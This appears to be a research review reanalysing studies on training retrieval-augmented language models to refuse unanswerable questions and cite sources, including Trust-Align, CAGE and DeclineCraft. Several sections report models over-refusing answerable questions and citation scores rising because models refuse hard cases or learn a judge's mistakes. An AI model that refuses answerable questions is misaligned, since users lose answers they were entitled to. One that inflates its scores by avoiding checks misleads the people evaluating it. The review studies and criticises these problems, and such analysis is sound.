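| Fixed reward of 0.20 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

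AWA-RL removed over a third of the wrong answers but lowered the share of correct ones by 2.3 percentage points. The fixed reward removed about as many wrong answers but lowered the share of correct ones by 6.4 points. This is good evidence for varying the reward by question, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and the best $\gamma$ has to be found by trial.

The method does not teach the documents-only rule, because the reward depends on whether the agent can answer correctly, not on whether its search results contain the answer. A correct answer from memory still earns the full reward of 1. To encourage the use of evidence, the researchers add a reward for citing documents that cover the necessary facts and a penalty for redundant citations. After rescaling, the coverage reward has a weight of 3, and the outcome reward for answering or refusing has a weight of 2. Citations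 therefore carry the most weight in the agent's training, but the published results contain no citation scores.

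## Whether refusal training improves citations

A higher citation score after Trust-Align or Ground-GRPO may come from better citations or from refusing the harder questions. The most direct way to tell these apart is to train the same model without unanswerable questions.

### Training with and without unanswerable questions

Song and colleagues ran this test with two models on ASQA. They trained one version of each model on all the Trust-Align pairs and another on only the pairs with answerable questions, so that no preferred response was a refusal.

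| Model | Training questions | Answered | Refusal score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8b | Answerable only | 100% | 39.15 | 81.39 |
| LLaMA-3-8b | Both kinds | 56.43% | 65.49 | 88.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Answerable only | 100% | 39.15 | 77.37 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Both kinds | 65.30% | 66.12 | 83.94 |

When the training data included the unanswerable questions, citation F1 was 6.9 points higher for LLaMA-3-8b and 6.6 points higher for LLaMA-2-7b. But the two LLaMA-3-8b scores are averages over different sets of questions. The lower score covers all 948 questions, and the higher one covers only the 535 that the model answered.

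The two versions also differed in the amount of training data, because dropping the unanswerable questions removed about a third of the training pairs. The remaining pairs presumably still included over-refusals as rejected responses, which would have taught the model never to refuse.

A comparison with FRONT, the earlier method for improving citations, avoids the problem of scoring models on different questions. LLaMA-2-7b answered all 948 questions after training with FRONT, with a citation F1 of 68.86. The version trained with Trust-Align on answerable questions alone also answered all 948 and scored 77.37. Trust-Align's examples of good and bad citations therefore improved the score by 8.5 points without any refusals, which is over half of the full method's 15.1-point lead over FRONT. For LLaMA-3-8b, they account for 15.3 of 22.1 points, on almost identical questions.

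The 8.5-point difference would shrink to 3.8 points with the higher score that FRONT's original paper reports for LLaMA-2-7b. These results are still decent evidence that Trust-Align improves citations, but they don't show whether its refusal examples contribute.

### How much selection could explain

Song and colleagues do not estimate how much of the rise comes from answering fewer questions, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the refusing model answers. Suppose refusal training had no effect on citations, so that both versions cite equally well on those questions. The score of the version that answers everything is then approximately

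$$
F_{\text{all}} \approx a\,F_{\text{kept}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{dropped}}.
$$

For LLaMA-3-8b, this gives

$$
F_{\text{dropped}} \approx \frac{81.39 - 0.5643 \times 88.26}{0.4357} \approx 72.5.
$$

The same calculation gives about 65.0 for LLaMA-2-7b. Selection alone would explain the whole rise if the always-answering versions averaged about 72.5 and 65.0 on the questions the refusing versions dropped. The calculation is approximate because citation F1 is computed from average recall and average precision rather than averaged over questions.

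The next table shows how the conclusion for LLaMA-3-8b depends on this unknown score. Its last column is the part of the refusing model's 88.26 that selection would not explain.

| Always-answering model on the 413 dropped questions | Same model on the 535 kept questions | Effect of refusal training on citations |
|---|---|---|
| 81.4 | 81.4 | +6.9 |
| 77.0 | 84.8 | +3.5 |
| 72.5 | 88.3 | 0 |
| 65.0 | 94.0 | −5.8 |

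A score of 72.5 on the dropped questions is quite plausible. The refusing model dropped 219 questions that the documents do not answer, and a model that answers such a question has little to cite.

The answerability labels limit how much of the rise this explanation can account for. Answerable questions make up 64% of the test set and 78% of the questions that the refusing LLaMA-3-8b answered. If this shift alone caused the rise, citation F1 would have to be about 99.7 on answerable questions and 48 on unanswerable ones. For LLaMA-2-7b, the figures would be about 98 and 40. Such near-perfect citation on answerable questions is not believable for these models. A 25-point gap is more believable, and would account for about half of LLaMA-3-8b's rise.

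Selection can also occur within each kind of question. The refusing model refused to answer 194 answerable questions, possibly those with the weakest evidence. If so, its remaining answers would probably be noticeably more complete. They contained 74.2% of the available claims, compared with 72.2% for the version that answered all 610 answerable questions. This small difference weakly suggests that the questions it kept were not much easier, although a question can be easy to answer and still hard to cite.

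Averaging the always-answering model's citation scores over only the 535 questions that the refusing model answered would settle whether refusal training improves citations. This requires no further training, because the always-answering model has already answered all 948 questions. An average close to 88 would mean that refusal training did not improve the citations, while one close to 81 would mean that it produced the whole gain. The appendices by Song and colleagues do not include this comparison, and neither do two later papers that use their test sets, *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* and *CAGE*.

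### Refusals by instruction

Prompting a model to refuse can raise its citation scores without any training. On ASQA, GPT-4's citation F1 rose from 79.70 under the default prompt to 84.35 under the refusal prompt, while the share of questions it answered fell from 92.7% to 86.8%.

There is a limit to what selection can do here. If a model keeps some of its answers unchanged and drops the rest, its score rises most when the dropped answers all had a score of zero. With answered ratios of $a_0$ before and $a_1$ after, the highest possible score is

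$$
F_{\max} = F_{\text{before}} \times \frac{a_0}{a_1}.
$$

The table applies this limit to GPT-4 under the two prompts, and to GPT-4o before and after supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Align's preferred responses.

| Model and change | Test set | Answered | Citation F1 | Limit from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, refusal prompt | ASQA | 92.7% → 86.8% | 79.70 → 84.35 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4, refusal prompt | QAMPARI | 87.7% → 73.4% | 30.02 → 35.45 | 35.9 |
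| GPT-4, refusal prompt | ELI5 | 82.8% → 61.5% | 48.33 → 61.84 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning | ASQA | 84.5% → 74.3% | 73.66 → 87.54 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning | QAMPARI | 60.4% → 34.6% | 20.43 → 53.64 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning | ELI5 | 66.1% → 25.5% | 37.71 → 56.09 | 97.8 |

All three of GPT-4's gains are just within the limit, so selection could explain them only if the dropped answers had almost no supported citations. That is likely on QAMPARI, where 140 of the 143 dropped answers were to unanswerable questions. A question is unanswerable if the entailment model TRUE detects no support in the documents for any of the expected items. An item in an answer to such a question can therefore get citation credit only if the reference list omits it or TRUE makes a mistake.

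On ASQA and ELI5, the dropped answers may also have low scores because some contain uncited sentences about missing information. Under the default prompt, a model may write that the documents do not give a clear answer and add some related facts. If the response counts as an answer, each uncited sentence about missing information has a recall of 0. The refusal prompt replaces such responses with a stock apology, which citation F1 ignores.

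Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not fit this pattern. Its citation F1 on ASQA rose from 58.88 to 68.35 under the refusal prompt, although the share of questions it answered also rose slightly, from 82.5% to 84.6%. The wording of the prompt probably changed how it formatted its answers. On QAMPARI, it answered the same share of questions under both prompts, but its correctness score rose from 0 to 28.40 and its citation score from 0 to 32.83. Comparing the two prompts therefore does not isolate the effect of refusals.

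Fine-tuned GPT-4o exceeds the limit by 3.7 points on ASQA and 18.0 on QAMPARI. Selection cannot explain the excess if the fine-tuned model answered only questions that the original would also have answered. This is the best evidence in the paper that training on Trust-Align's data improves citations beyond the effect of selection. But the data contain well-cited answers as well as refusals, and the answers are the more obvious cause of the improvement. On QAMPARI, practice with the list format probably helped too.

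### Removing one kind of error at a time

Another experiment by Song and colleagues removes the training pairs for one group of errors and keeps the others. Refusal errors are over-refusals and answers to unanswerable questions. Each cell below gives the share of questions that LLaMA-2-7b answered, followed by its citation F1.

| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 65.3% / 83.94 | 31.1% / 51.33 | 21.6% / 48.43 |
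| Without refusal errors | 79.1% / 81.85 | 31.1% / 48.12 | 28.3% / 41.18 |
| Without citation errors | 77.3% / 81.51 | 33.1% / 46.91 | 26.7% / 42.81 |
| Without inaccurate answers | 77.7% / 81.20 | 33.4% / 46.17 | 27.6% / 38.28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.2% / 79.61 | 31.6% / 46.37 | 29.5% / 39.59 |

The QAMPARI column looks like evidence that refusal training improves citations. Without the refusal errors, citation F1 fell by 3.2 points, although the model answered exactly the same share of questions. A drop in the number of answers therefore cannot explain the fall, but the model may have answered different questions.

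Removing either of the other two groups of errors lowered citation F1 on QAMPARI more than removing the refusal errors did. The score fell by 4.4 points without the citation errors and by 5.2 without the inaccurate answers. One explanation for all three drops is that the model had fewer pairs to learn from.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, the same fully trained model has a citation F1 of 49.42 on QAMPARI, not 51.33. Measured from that score, the drop from removing the refusal errors is only 1.3 points.

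On ASQA and ELI5, every ablated model answered more questions than the full model, so selection may again account for some of the difference. Even removing the citation errors raised the answered ratio on ASQA from 65.3% to 77.3%. Training on one type of error also changes other behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate refusals. Removing the refusal errors did not stop the model from refusing, probably because it had learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning.

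### More refusals with worse citations

Refusing most questions does not guarantee a high citation score. On ELI5, FRONT had a higher citation F1 than Trust-Align for five of the nine models: LLaMA-2-7b, Phi3.5-mini, and the Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With LLaMA-2-7b, FRONT answered every question and scored 52.72, while Trust-Align answered 21.6% and scored 47.35. Song and colleagues write that citation F1 improved over the baselines in 24 of 27 comparisons, but their tables show 22.

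These five cases are evidence against the idea that learning to refuse improves a model's citations. If the refusing models answered easier questions, their citations were even worse relative to FRONT's than the scores suggest. But the questions they answered may not have been easier, since more than half of the 249 ELI5 questions that Phi3.5-mini answered after Trust-Align were labeled unanswerable.

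Song and colleagues suspect that the reference claims for ELI5 hurt the citations. For a question about how fitness trackers detect sleep, one claim is that the trackers combine heart rate with inactivity, and the other two repeat those factors separately. Overlapping claims give the model a less clear example of which document supports which statement.

### Adding refusals in a second stage

Ground-GRPO adds unanswerable questions only in its second stage, so its first-stage results show citation quality before the model practised refusing. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* gives exact results for each stage on ExpertQA, for three models that reason before they answer. Each cell shows the answered ratio and citation F1.

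| Training | Qwen3-4b | Qwen3-8b | LLaMA-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% / 40.77 | 82.6% / 42.72 | 98.0% / 23.48 |
| First stage only | 94.3% / 49.98 | 99.4% / 50.83 | 98.5% / 28.50 |
| Second stage only | 85.1% / 52.37 | 80.8% / 48.95 | 97.7% / 32.96 |
| Both stages | 68.5% / 52.29 | 52.7% / 57.09 | 45.5% / 39.44 |

The first stage raised citation F1 by 5.0 to 9.2 points while all three models answered more questions. This is good evidence that rewarding citations improves them without refusal training.

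Adding the second stage raised citation F1 by another 2.3 to 10.9 points, but the models also refused far more often. Selection alone would explain these gains if the newly refused questions had averaged a citation F1 of about 44 for both Qwen3 models and 19 for LLaMA-3.1, which is quite plausible. The second stage also has ten times as many training questions as the first and continues to reward citations, so extra citation training is a third possible cause.

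Qwen3-4b's citation F1 did not improve when the model refused more questions. After the second stage alone, it answered 85.1% of the questions with a citation F1 of 52.37. After both stages, it answered 68.5% with a citation F1 of 52.29.

The models that answer without reasoning showed the opposite pattern on ExpertQA. Only Qwen3-8b learned to refuse, and only its citation F1 rose, from 54.19 to 82.54. Qwen3-4b and LLaMA-3.1-8b answered nearly everything after training, and their scores fell by 6.5 and 0.7 points. Qwen3-8b's score could have risen just because it stopped answering questions with lower citation scores, if those questions had averaged about 42 before training. Learning to refuse may also be associated with better citations, but three models are too few to tell.

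The clearest gains without extra refusals came when Ground-GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Align's preferred responses. On ELI5, Qwen3-8b's citation F1 rose from 38.68 to 53.38, while the share of questions it answered rose from 15.8% to 38.8%. Gemma-2-9b's citation F1 rose from 48.87 to 64.37, while the share it answered barely changed, from 25.2% to 26.1%. A citation score can therefore rise by about 15 points for reasons other than answering fewer questions. The results do not show that refusals are useless, because these models had already learned to refuse.

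### Correct answers that the documents lack

If refusal training teaches a model to rely on its documents, the model should give fewer answers from memory. Song and colleagues measured correct claims that do not appear in the documents. On ASQA, LLaMA-3-8b scored 8.65% and LLaMA-2-7b scored 8.15% after Trust-Align, while GPT-4 scored 12.71% and GPT-3.5 scored 9.74% with only a refusal prompt.

This measure has its own selection problem. The formula is meant to count claims only on unanswerable questions, but as printed it averages over all the questions a model answers. A model can therefore lower its result by answering fewer unanswerable questions, even if it uses its memory just as much when it answers them. Unanswerable questions made up 29% of the questions GPT-4 answered, 26% of GPT-3.5's and 22% of the trained LLaMA-3-8b's. Dividing each result by that share gives about 44% for GPT-4,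 38% for GPT-3.5 and 39% for LLaMA-3-8b, so the trained model no longer looks better than GPT-3.5.

The three models also differ in the knowledge they contain. A fairer test would use the measure to compare the two versions of LLaMA-3-8b trained with and without refusals, but the paper does not report that comparison.

A second measure is the share of wrong items in QAMPARI lists that are absent from the documents. This share was 15.59% for LLaMA-3-8b with prompting alone and 4.37% after Trust-Align. The measure uses only answerable questions, so a change in the number of unanswerable ones cannot affect it. But the prompted model answered only about 24 answerable questions, compared with 147 for the trained model. The drop is consistent with Trust-Align making models keep to their documents, but it does not separate the effect of the refusals from that of the cited answers or establish that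 the documents caused the answers.

### Separating the decision from the writing

*CAGE* describes a system that uses different models for refusals and citations. One model, the map builder, reads the question and five documents, then maps each part of a possible answer to the documents that support it. If no part has support, the map is empty and the system refuses to answer. Otherwise, a second model, the writer, turns each part into a sentence and cites the documents listed for it in the map.

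The map builder's 7,800 training examples include unsupported questions, so the system as a whole is trained to refuse. The writer's 2,300 examples appear to contain only supported answers, and its prompt rules out refusal when the map contains any evidence. Comparing writers therefore shows how much citations can vary while the decision to answer stays nearly fixed.

With a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B as the map builder, the refusal score on ASQA stayed between 69.8 and 70.1 for seven writer models, from Qwen-2.5-0.5B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their citation F1 varied widely, from 70.49 to 94.48. The paper doesn't report answered ratios, but refusal scores this close suggest that the writers answered almost the same questions.

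The closest result to a test without refusal training used GPT-5.5, with no fine-tuning, to map the evidence and Qwen2.5-7B to write the answers. On ASQA, this combination had a refusal score of 61.71 and a citation F1 of 82.66. When GPT-5.5 answered the questions directly, its refusal score was almost the same, at 61.54, but its citation F1 was 70.69. Mapping the evidence first probably made most of the difference. The comparison does not isolate that effect, because Qwen2.5-7B had been fine-tuned on cited answers and the two systems may not have answered the same questions, even with similar refusal scores.

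The paper also splits each ASQA answer into individual facts and uses TRUE to check them against all five documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly, 83.48% of its answers contained at least one unsupported fact. With the fine-tuned map builder, the figure was 18.94%.

The answers themselves must have changed, because selection alone cannot explain this drop. At most 157 of Claude's 948 direct answers were free of unsupported facts. Since 81% of the remaining answers were free of them, no more than about 193 answers could have remained if the map had only filtered the direct answers. A system that answers 193 of 948 questions can have an $F1_{\text{ans}}$ of at most 48, and its correctness score cannot exceed its $F1_{\text{ans}}$. The reported correctness score was 65.29.

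Part of the change may come from the writer's use of short sentences with one fact each, which leave less room for unsupported details. But the share of individual facts without support also fell, from 40.85% to 5.77%, so shorter answers don't fully explain the change. The result is strong evidence that a system can improve the support for its answers, though the improvement came mainly from the map rather than the refusals.

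### One judge for labels, training and scores

Trust-Align uses TRUE to score the citations in its tests, as well as to label questions for training and testing. It also used TRUE to choose which documents the preferred answers cited and to rate the severity of citation errors in the rejected answers.

Song and colleagues argue that the same model should ideally check the reference claims and evaluate the responses, to avoid improper evaluations. They have a point, because a system trained on one definition of support would look worse than it is under another. But when TRUE does both jobs, training can teach a system TRUE's mistakes, and repeating them will raise its test score.

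Refusals make TRUE's errors more misleading. Some of the ASQA questions that TRUE classified as unanswerable probably have an answer in their documents. If a model answers one of these questions correctly and cites the right document, TRUE may well make the same mistake when it scores the citation. A model trained to refuse these questions avoids the low scores, so its citation F1 rises even though readers lose correct answers with good citations.

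Two further experiments by Song and colleagues address this concern, but neither resolves it. In the first, they used text search alone to relabel which test questions were answerable. TRUE still scored the citations, so the experiment tested the answerability labels, not the citation scores. Citation F1 for the trained models on ASQA still changed by 0.6 and 1.0 points, although its formula doesn't use the labels. Differences of about a point in these tables therefore mean little.

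In the second experiment, GPT-4 found and corrected the errors in the training responses, including their citations. LLaMA-2-7b trained on these pairs had a citation F1 of 78.47 on ASQA, compared with 83.94 when trained on the standard data. It also scored 2.5 points lower on QAMPARI and 6.1 lower on ELI5. The standard data may be better, or they may teach the model to write answers that TRUE scores highly. A different judge or human annotators would have to score both sets of answers to distinguish between these explanations.

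*CAGE* used GPT-5.5 to check support in its training data and used TRUE only for testing. Its gains therefore cannot come from training on TRUE's outputs, although they still depend on TRUE's accuracy as a scorer.

Earlier work gives a rough idea of how large the inflation could be for Trust-Align. When Gao and colleagues used TRUE to select answers, human annotators found only about half the gain on ASQA that TRUE measured. If the same ratio applied to LLaMA-3-8b's 6.9-point gain from the unanswerable questions, human annotators would find a gain of about 3.7 points, before any allowance for selection.

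## Refusal-trained models on new questions and retrieval setups

Trust-Align's training questions come from the same three datasets as most of its tests, so a model could do well by learning what unanswerable questions tend to look like in each dataset. ExpertQA is a better check because the training data contained none of its questions.

The ability to refuse the right questions carried over to ExpertQA. After Trust-Align, the nine models had refusal scores between 56.9 and 69.6, compared with about 50 for refusing at random. All nine also had higher Trust-Scores than with FRONT, though Qwen-2.5-7b's was only 0.7 points higher. TRUE helped label the questions in both training and testing, so these results show transfer to new topics under the same definition of answerability.

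### Equal totals on ExpertQA

Song and colleagues emphasise that LLaMA-3-8b, after Trust-Align, overtook GPT-4 on ExpertQA, with a Trust-Score of 54.85 against 54.69. GPT-4 had no extra training, only a prompt that asked for refusals. LLaMA-3-8b answered 16.41% of the questions, while GPT-4 answered 72.20%.

About 31.4% of the ExpertQA questions are answerable. Together with the refusal scores and answered ratios, this is enough to calculate how many answerable and unanswerable questions each model answered. The first two rows below give these counts per 1,000 questions.

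| | LLaMA-3-8b, Trust-Align | GPT-4, refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered, of 314 | 119 | 283 |
| Unanswerable questions answered, of 686 | 45 | 439 |
| Refusal score | 67.07 | 52.91 |
| Answer correctness | 27.36 | 41.32 |
| Citation F1, answered questions only | 70.11 | 69.83 |
| Trust-Score | 54.85 | 54.69 |

LLaMA-3-8b gains 4.7 points of Trust-Score from its refusal decisions and loses nearly the same amount on correctness. It refused 62% of the questions that the documents answer, while GPT-4 refused 10%. Across all answerable questions, LLaMA-3-8b supplied about 21% of the claims available in the documents and GPT-4 supplied about 68%.

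GPT-4 answered 64% of the unanswerable questions, but the labels probably exaggerate this weakness. About 61% of its answers were to questions labelled unanswerable. Its overall citation F1 was 69.83, so even if its citations on answerable questions were perfect, its scores on the others must have averaged at least about 50. TRUE therefore accepted many of the citations in answers that Trust-Score counts as mistakes. This can happen when the documents support a reasonable answer that makes none of the three reference claims. TRUE's low accuracy on ExpertQA may also contribute.

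After Trust-Align, LLaMA-3.2-3b had the lowest answered ratio, 7.24%, and the highest citation F1, 78.35, but its correctness score was 11.72. As on ELI5, though, frequent refusals did not guarantee better citations than FRONT's. For LLaMA-2-7b, Qwen-2.5-7b and Phi3.5-mini, citation F1 was 4 to 12 points lower with Trust-Align than with FRONT, although Trust-Align answered at most 26% of the questions and FRONT answered between 66% and 100%.

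### Questions newer than the documents

A test set can avoid disputed labels by asking about things that did not exist when the documents were written. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) does this with the video game Minecraft, which keeps gaining new items and creatures. The searchable documents are 2,642 pages of the Minecraft Wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions about facts on those pages and 300 unanswerable ones about facts from pages created later.

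Each question begins with a short scenario based on the old pages. In one, a player is riding a horse across the plains and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The wiki page for copper horse armor dates from July 2025, so a search of the old pages finds only the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. The right response is to say that the information is missing.

Thakur and colleagues distinguish this refusal from two kinds of error:

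- Gemma 4 31B refused correctly. It replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists.
- Qwen3 32B denied the premise. It stated that copper horse armor is not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points.
- Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, invented a value of 8 points. The true value is 4.

The documents do not support a premise denial, though it can look like caution, because an item may exist even if the pages do not mention it. The distinction between denials and refusals also has a large effect on the results. With one round of retrieval, Command A refused correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting denials as refusals would raise these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%.

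This strict scoring is reasonable for people who ask about new products or laws, since they may believe a false denial. But it is somewhat harsh as a test of the models, because the prompt included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' training data. Such a warning might have turned many denials into refusals.

The benchmark allows answers from parametric knowledge, so a refusal is correct only if the model could not have learned the fact in training either. To test whether models had learned these facts, Thakur and colleagues gave them the unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy, 19.8%. Its training data end in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so its correct answers must have been guesses based on older game rules. Models with unknown training cut-offs did no better, so there is no sign that they had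 learned the new pages.

A language model labeled the responses as refusals, denials or answers. Its labels matched the majority vote of three people on 96% of 70 responses, which is good agreement for such a fine distinction.

### More refusals, fewer good answers

Thakur and colleagues tested two Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1, the model trained with rewards to explain what information is missing. They compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it was trained from, using one round of retrieval that supplied five passages. Abstain-R1 used its own prompt. The attempt rates for the two Qwen2.5 models under the standard prompt are calculated from their accuracy scores.

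| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly refused | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | not reported |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

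Trust-Align more than halved accuracy in both sizes, mainly through over-refusal. The 3B model refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions. These were barely harder than average, since the 40 other configurations that Thakur and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 65.7% on them and 68.5% on all 700. (A configuration is a model with its written reasoning, or "thinking", switched on or off.)

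Trust-Align also lowered accuracy on the questions its models still attempted, by roughly 5 points for the 3B model and 8 points for the 7B model. Thakur and colleagues note that the Trust-Align models were about as accurate on the questions they attempted as the original models were on theirs: 52.2% against 50.3% for the 3B model, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the 7B model. But the Trust-Align models attempted a slightly easier set. On that set, the original models' accuracy works out to about 57% for the 3B model and 65% for the 7B model.

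Part of the over-refusal could come from different rules about what the model may use. DeclineCraft invites the model to use its own knowledge, while Trust-Align trains models to answer only from the documents, so that refusing is correct if the search missed the relevant passage. However, the search found the passage behind the question in 91.0% of the answerable cases and missed it in only 63. Even if Trust-Align 3B refused all 63, the other 332 of its 395 refusals came when the passage was in the prompt.

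The rules therefore explain at most a sixth of the over-refusals. Other differences from the training set-up may explain more of them. The passages can be 1,500 characters long, compared with about 100 words for the Wikipedia passages used for ASQA and QAMPARI, and each question follows a scenario that is often irrelevant to the answer. Thakur and colleagues also used their own prompt for the Trust-Align models. Trust-Align's 56% over-refusal rate may therefore not hold in general, but users of a deployed system will also ask questions that differ from its training data.

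### Along the trade-off or beyond it

Any model can refuse more unanswerable questions if it also refuses more answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes this trade-off rather than improving on it. They compare the fine-tuned models with the best of the 40 other configurations. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking correctly refused 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, the same as Abstain-R1, and attempted more of the answerable ones (78.7%).

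That comparison sets small fine-tuned models against larger ones from other companies. It can show whether the fine-tuned models are competitive, but not whether the training improved their judgement. A fairer test is to ask what would happen if the original model's responses were replaced with refusals at random. Suppose a model attempts a share $t$ of the answerable questions and correctly refuses a share $C$ of the unanswerable ones. If random refusals reduce its attempts to $t'$, its correct refusals rise to

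$$
C' = 1 - (1 - C)\,\frac{t'}{t}.
$$

For Qwen2.5-3B, randomly cutting attempts to 43.6%, the same rate as Trust-Align, would give a correct-refusal rate of 71%. Trust-Align reached 89.3%, so its refusals were far from random. The 7B model also beat its random baseline, with 89.7% against 81%.

Much of that advantage disappears when the comparison starts from a better prompt. With Abstain-R1's prompt and no training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly refused 75.7% of the unanswerable questions. Adding random refusals until it attempted 43.6% of the answerable questions would raise this to 86%, within the 95% confidence interval for Trust-Align 3B (85.3% to 92.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash would reach 93% by the same method. Thakur and colleagues' conclusion holds up for Trust-Align and may even be generous.

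The explanation that training simply makes a model refuse more often is less convincing for Abstain-R1. With the same prompt, training raised correct refusals by 12 points and lowered attempts by under 3. Random refusals would have added only about 1 point for the same drop in attempts, and on 300 questions the difference is too large to be chance. The training therefore improved the model's judgement, although a larger model without it performs slightly better. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents and was penalised for refusing answerable questions, which may be why it over-refused less than Trust-Align.

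*RefusalBench* provides evidence on the same trade-off across more than 30 models. Each test item starts with a question that strong models could answer, and the question or its documents are then edited to introduce one of six flaws: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle. Models should still answer when the flaw is mild and refuse when it is medium or severe. On the single-document questions, models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates.

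GPT-4o is an extreme case, missing only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but refusing over 60% of the answerable questions. It would probably refuse fewer answerable questions in ordinary use, because the ones here all contain a mild flaw.

The benchmark's main results are harder to compare with the others because a refusal earns credit only if the model also names the right kind of flaw. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document (Claude-4-Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1), but a model can refuse more than half of the questions it should refuse and still score below 50%. Models often reported missing information when the real problem was something else, though refusing for the wrong reason would still have spared a reader a wrong answer.

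The benchmark also compares versions of OLMo-2 trained with supervised fine-tuning alone and with DPO. DPO raised refusal accuracy at every size and answer accuracy at every size except 7 billion parameters. General preference training, which is not designed to teach refusals, can thus improve both at once, though OLMo-2's refusal accuracy never exceeded 19.3%.

### How retrieval changes refusals

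In DeclineCraft, a single round of retrieval raised correct refusals from an average of 17.1% without documents to 56.4% with five passages, and the rise was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, 97.3% instead of 90.6%. A retrieved list of four kinds of horse armor, none of them copper, gives a model evidence that the copper kind is missing, which it lacks when it works from memory.

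Further rounds of retrieval undid some of this. In the iterative set-up, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request up to two more searches. Correct refusals fell to 46.4%, dropping significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and not rising significantly in any. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

One question asks for the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B invented three types when it had no documents and correctly refused to answer after one search. After more searches, it found the page on Magma Cubes, claimed that these are sometimes called Sulfur Cubes, and listed their sizes.

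The extra text may partly explain why models correctly refuse less often with iterative retrieval. Among 11 models, correct refusals averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. Doubling the passages lowered the average by 5.1 points, a little under half of the 11.9-point drop with iterative retrieval. The iterative setup also changes the search queries and asks the model whether it has enough information to answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of the extra text.

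More elaborate searching also tended to reduce refusals. Thakur and colleagues added a step that rewrites the query and another that reorders the results by relevance. With both, correct refusals fell from 54.7% to 49.8% on average, while accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Correct refusals fell for all 12 models tested, which suggests a real effect, but only 3 of the study's 60 comparisons between search methods were statistically significant for an individual model.

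Counting premise denials as refusals would not change these conclusions. One round of retrieval would still produce a significant rise in 32 configurations, and further rounds would still produce a significant drop in 22. However, one finding about thinking depends entirely on the strict scoring, which does not count denials as refusals. Without documents, thinking significantly lowered correct refusals for 8 of 13 models, but more than half of the lost refusals became premise denials. The average drop disappears if denials count as refusals.

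Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that just giving a model access to search reduced refusals. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and let the models run up to ten searches. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct refusals on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

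Search lowered refusal rates only slightly for most of the models. Hermes3-3B, a weak model, accounts for more than half of the total drop. Its refusal rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the rates of the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

The type of question probably explains why the two studies disagree about the first search. Xie and colleagues used questions about the unknown future, questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary details. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. A search will find a page that gives Tbilisi as the capital, and nothing on that page reveals the ambiguity. In DeclineCraft, questions are unanswerable because the documents lack a fact, so reading the documents helps to expose the problem. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues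 found that models refused more often when the search results contained evidence against answering.

When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its correct refusals kept falling. Song and colleagues trained and tested their models with a fixed set of five documents, and Thakur and colleagues report results for the fine-tuned models with only one round of retrieval, so neither study shows whether models trained to refuse still do so correctly after repeated searches.

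### Prompts and search components

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) built UAEval4RAG, a tool that writes unanswerable requests for any collection of documents, and described it in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The requests fall into six categories, including vague questions, nonsense, unsafe requests and requests for images from a text-only system. Only one category, out-of-database, matches the sense of "unanswerable" used in research on cited answers. For these requests, the tool takes facts from recent news and checks that the collection does not contain them.

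The overall score mixes easy and hard categories. On a collection built for TriviaQA, GPT-4o gave an acceptable response to 81% of the out-of-database requests but only 17% of the vague ones, for an overall score of 52.5%. A system could therefore have a poor overall score and still handle missing documents fairly well.

Peng and colleagues compared 27 combinations of search components and found that none was best on every collection. On TriviaQA, the simplest search with OpenAI's embeddings tied for the most correct answers to answerable questions (88.4%) but had the lowest share of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests (49.0%). Using GPT-4o to reorder the search results raised that share to 54.3% but cut correct answers to 77.6%.

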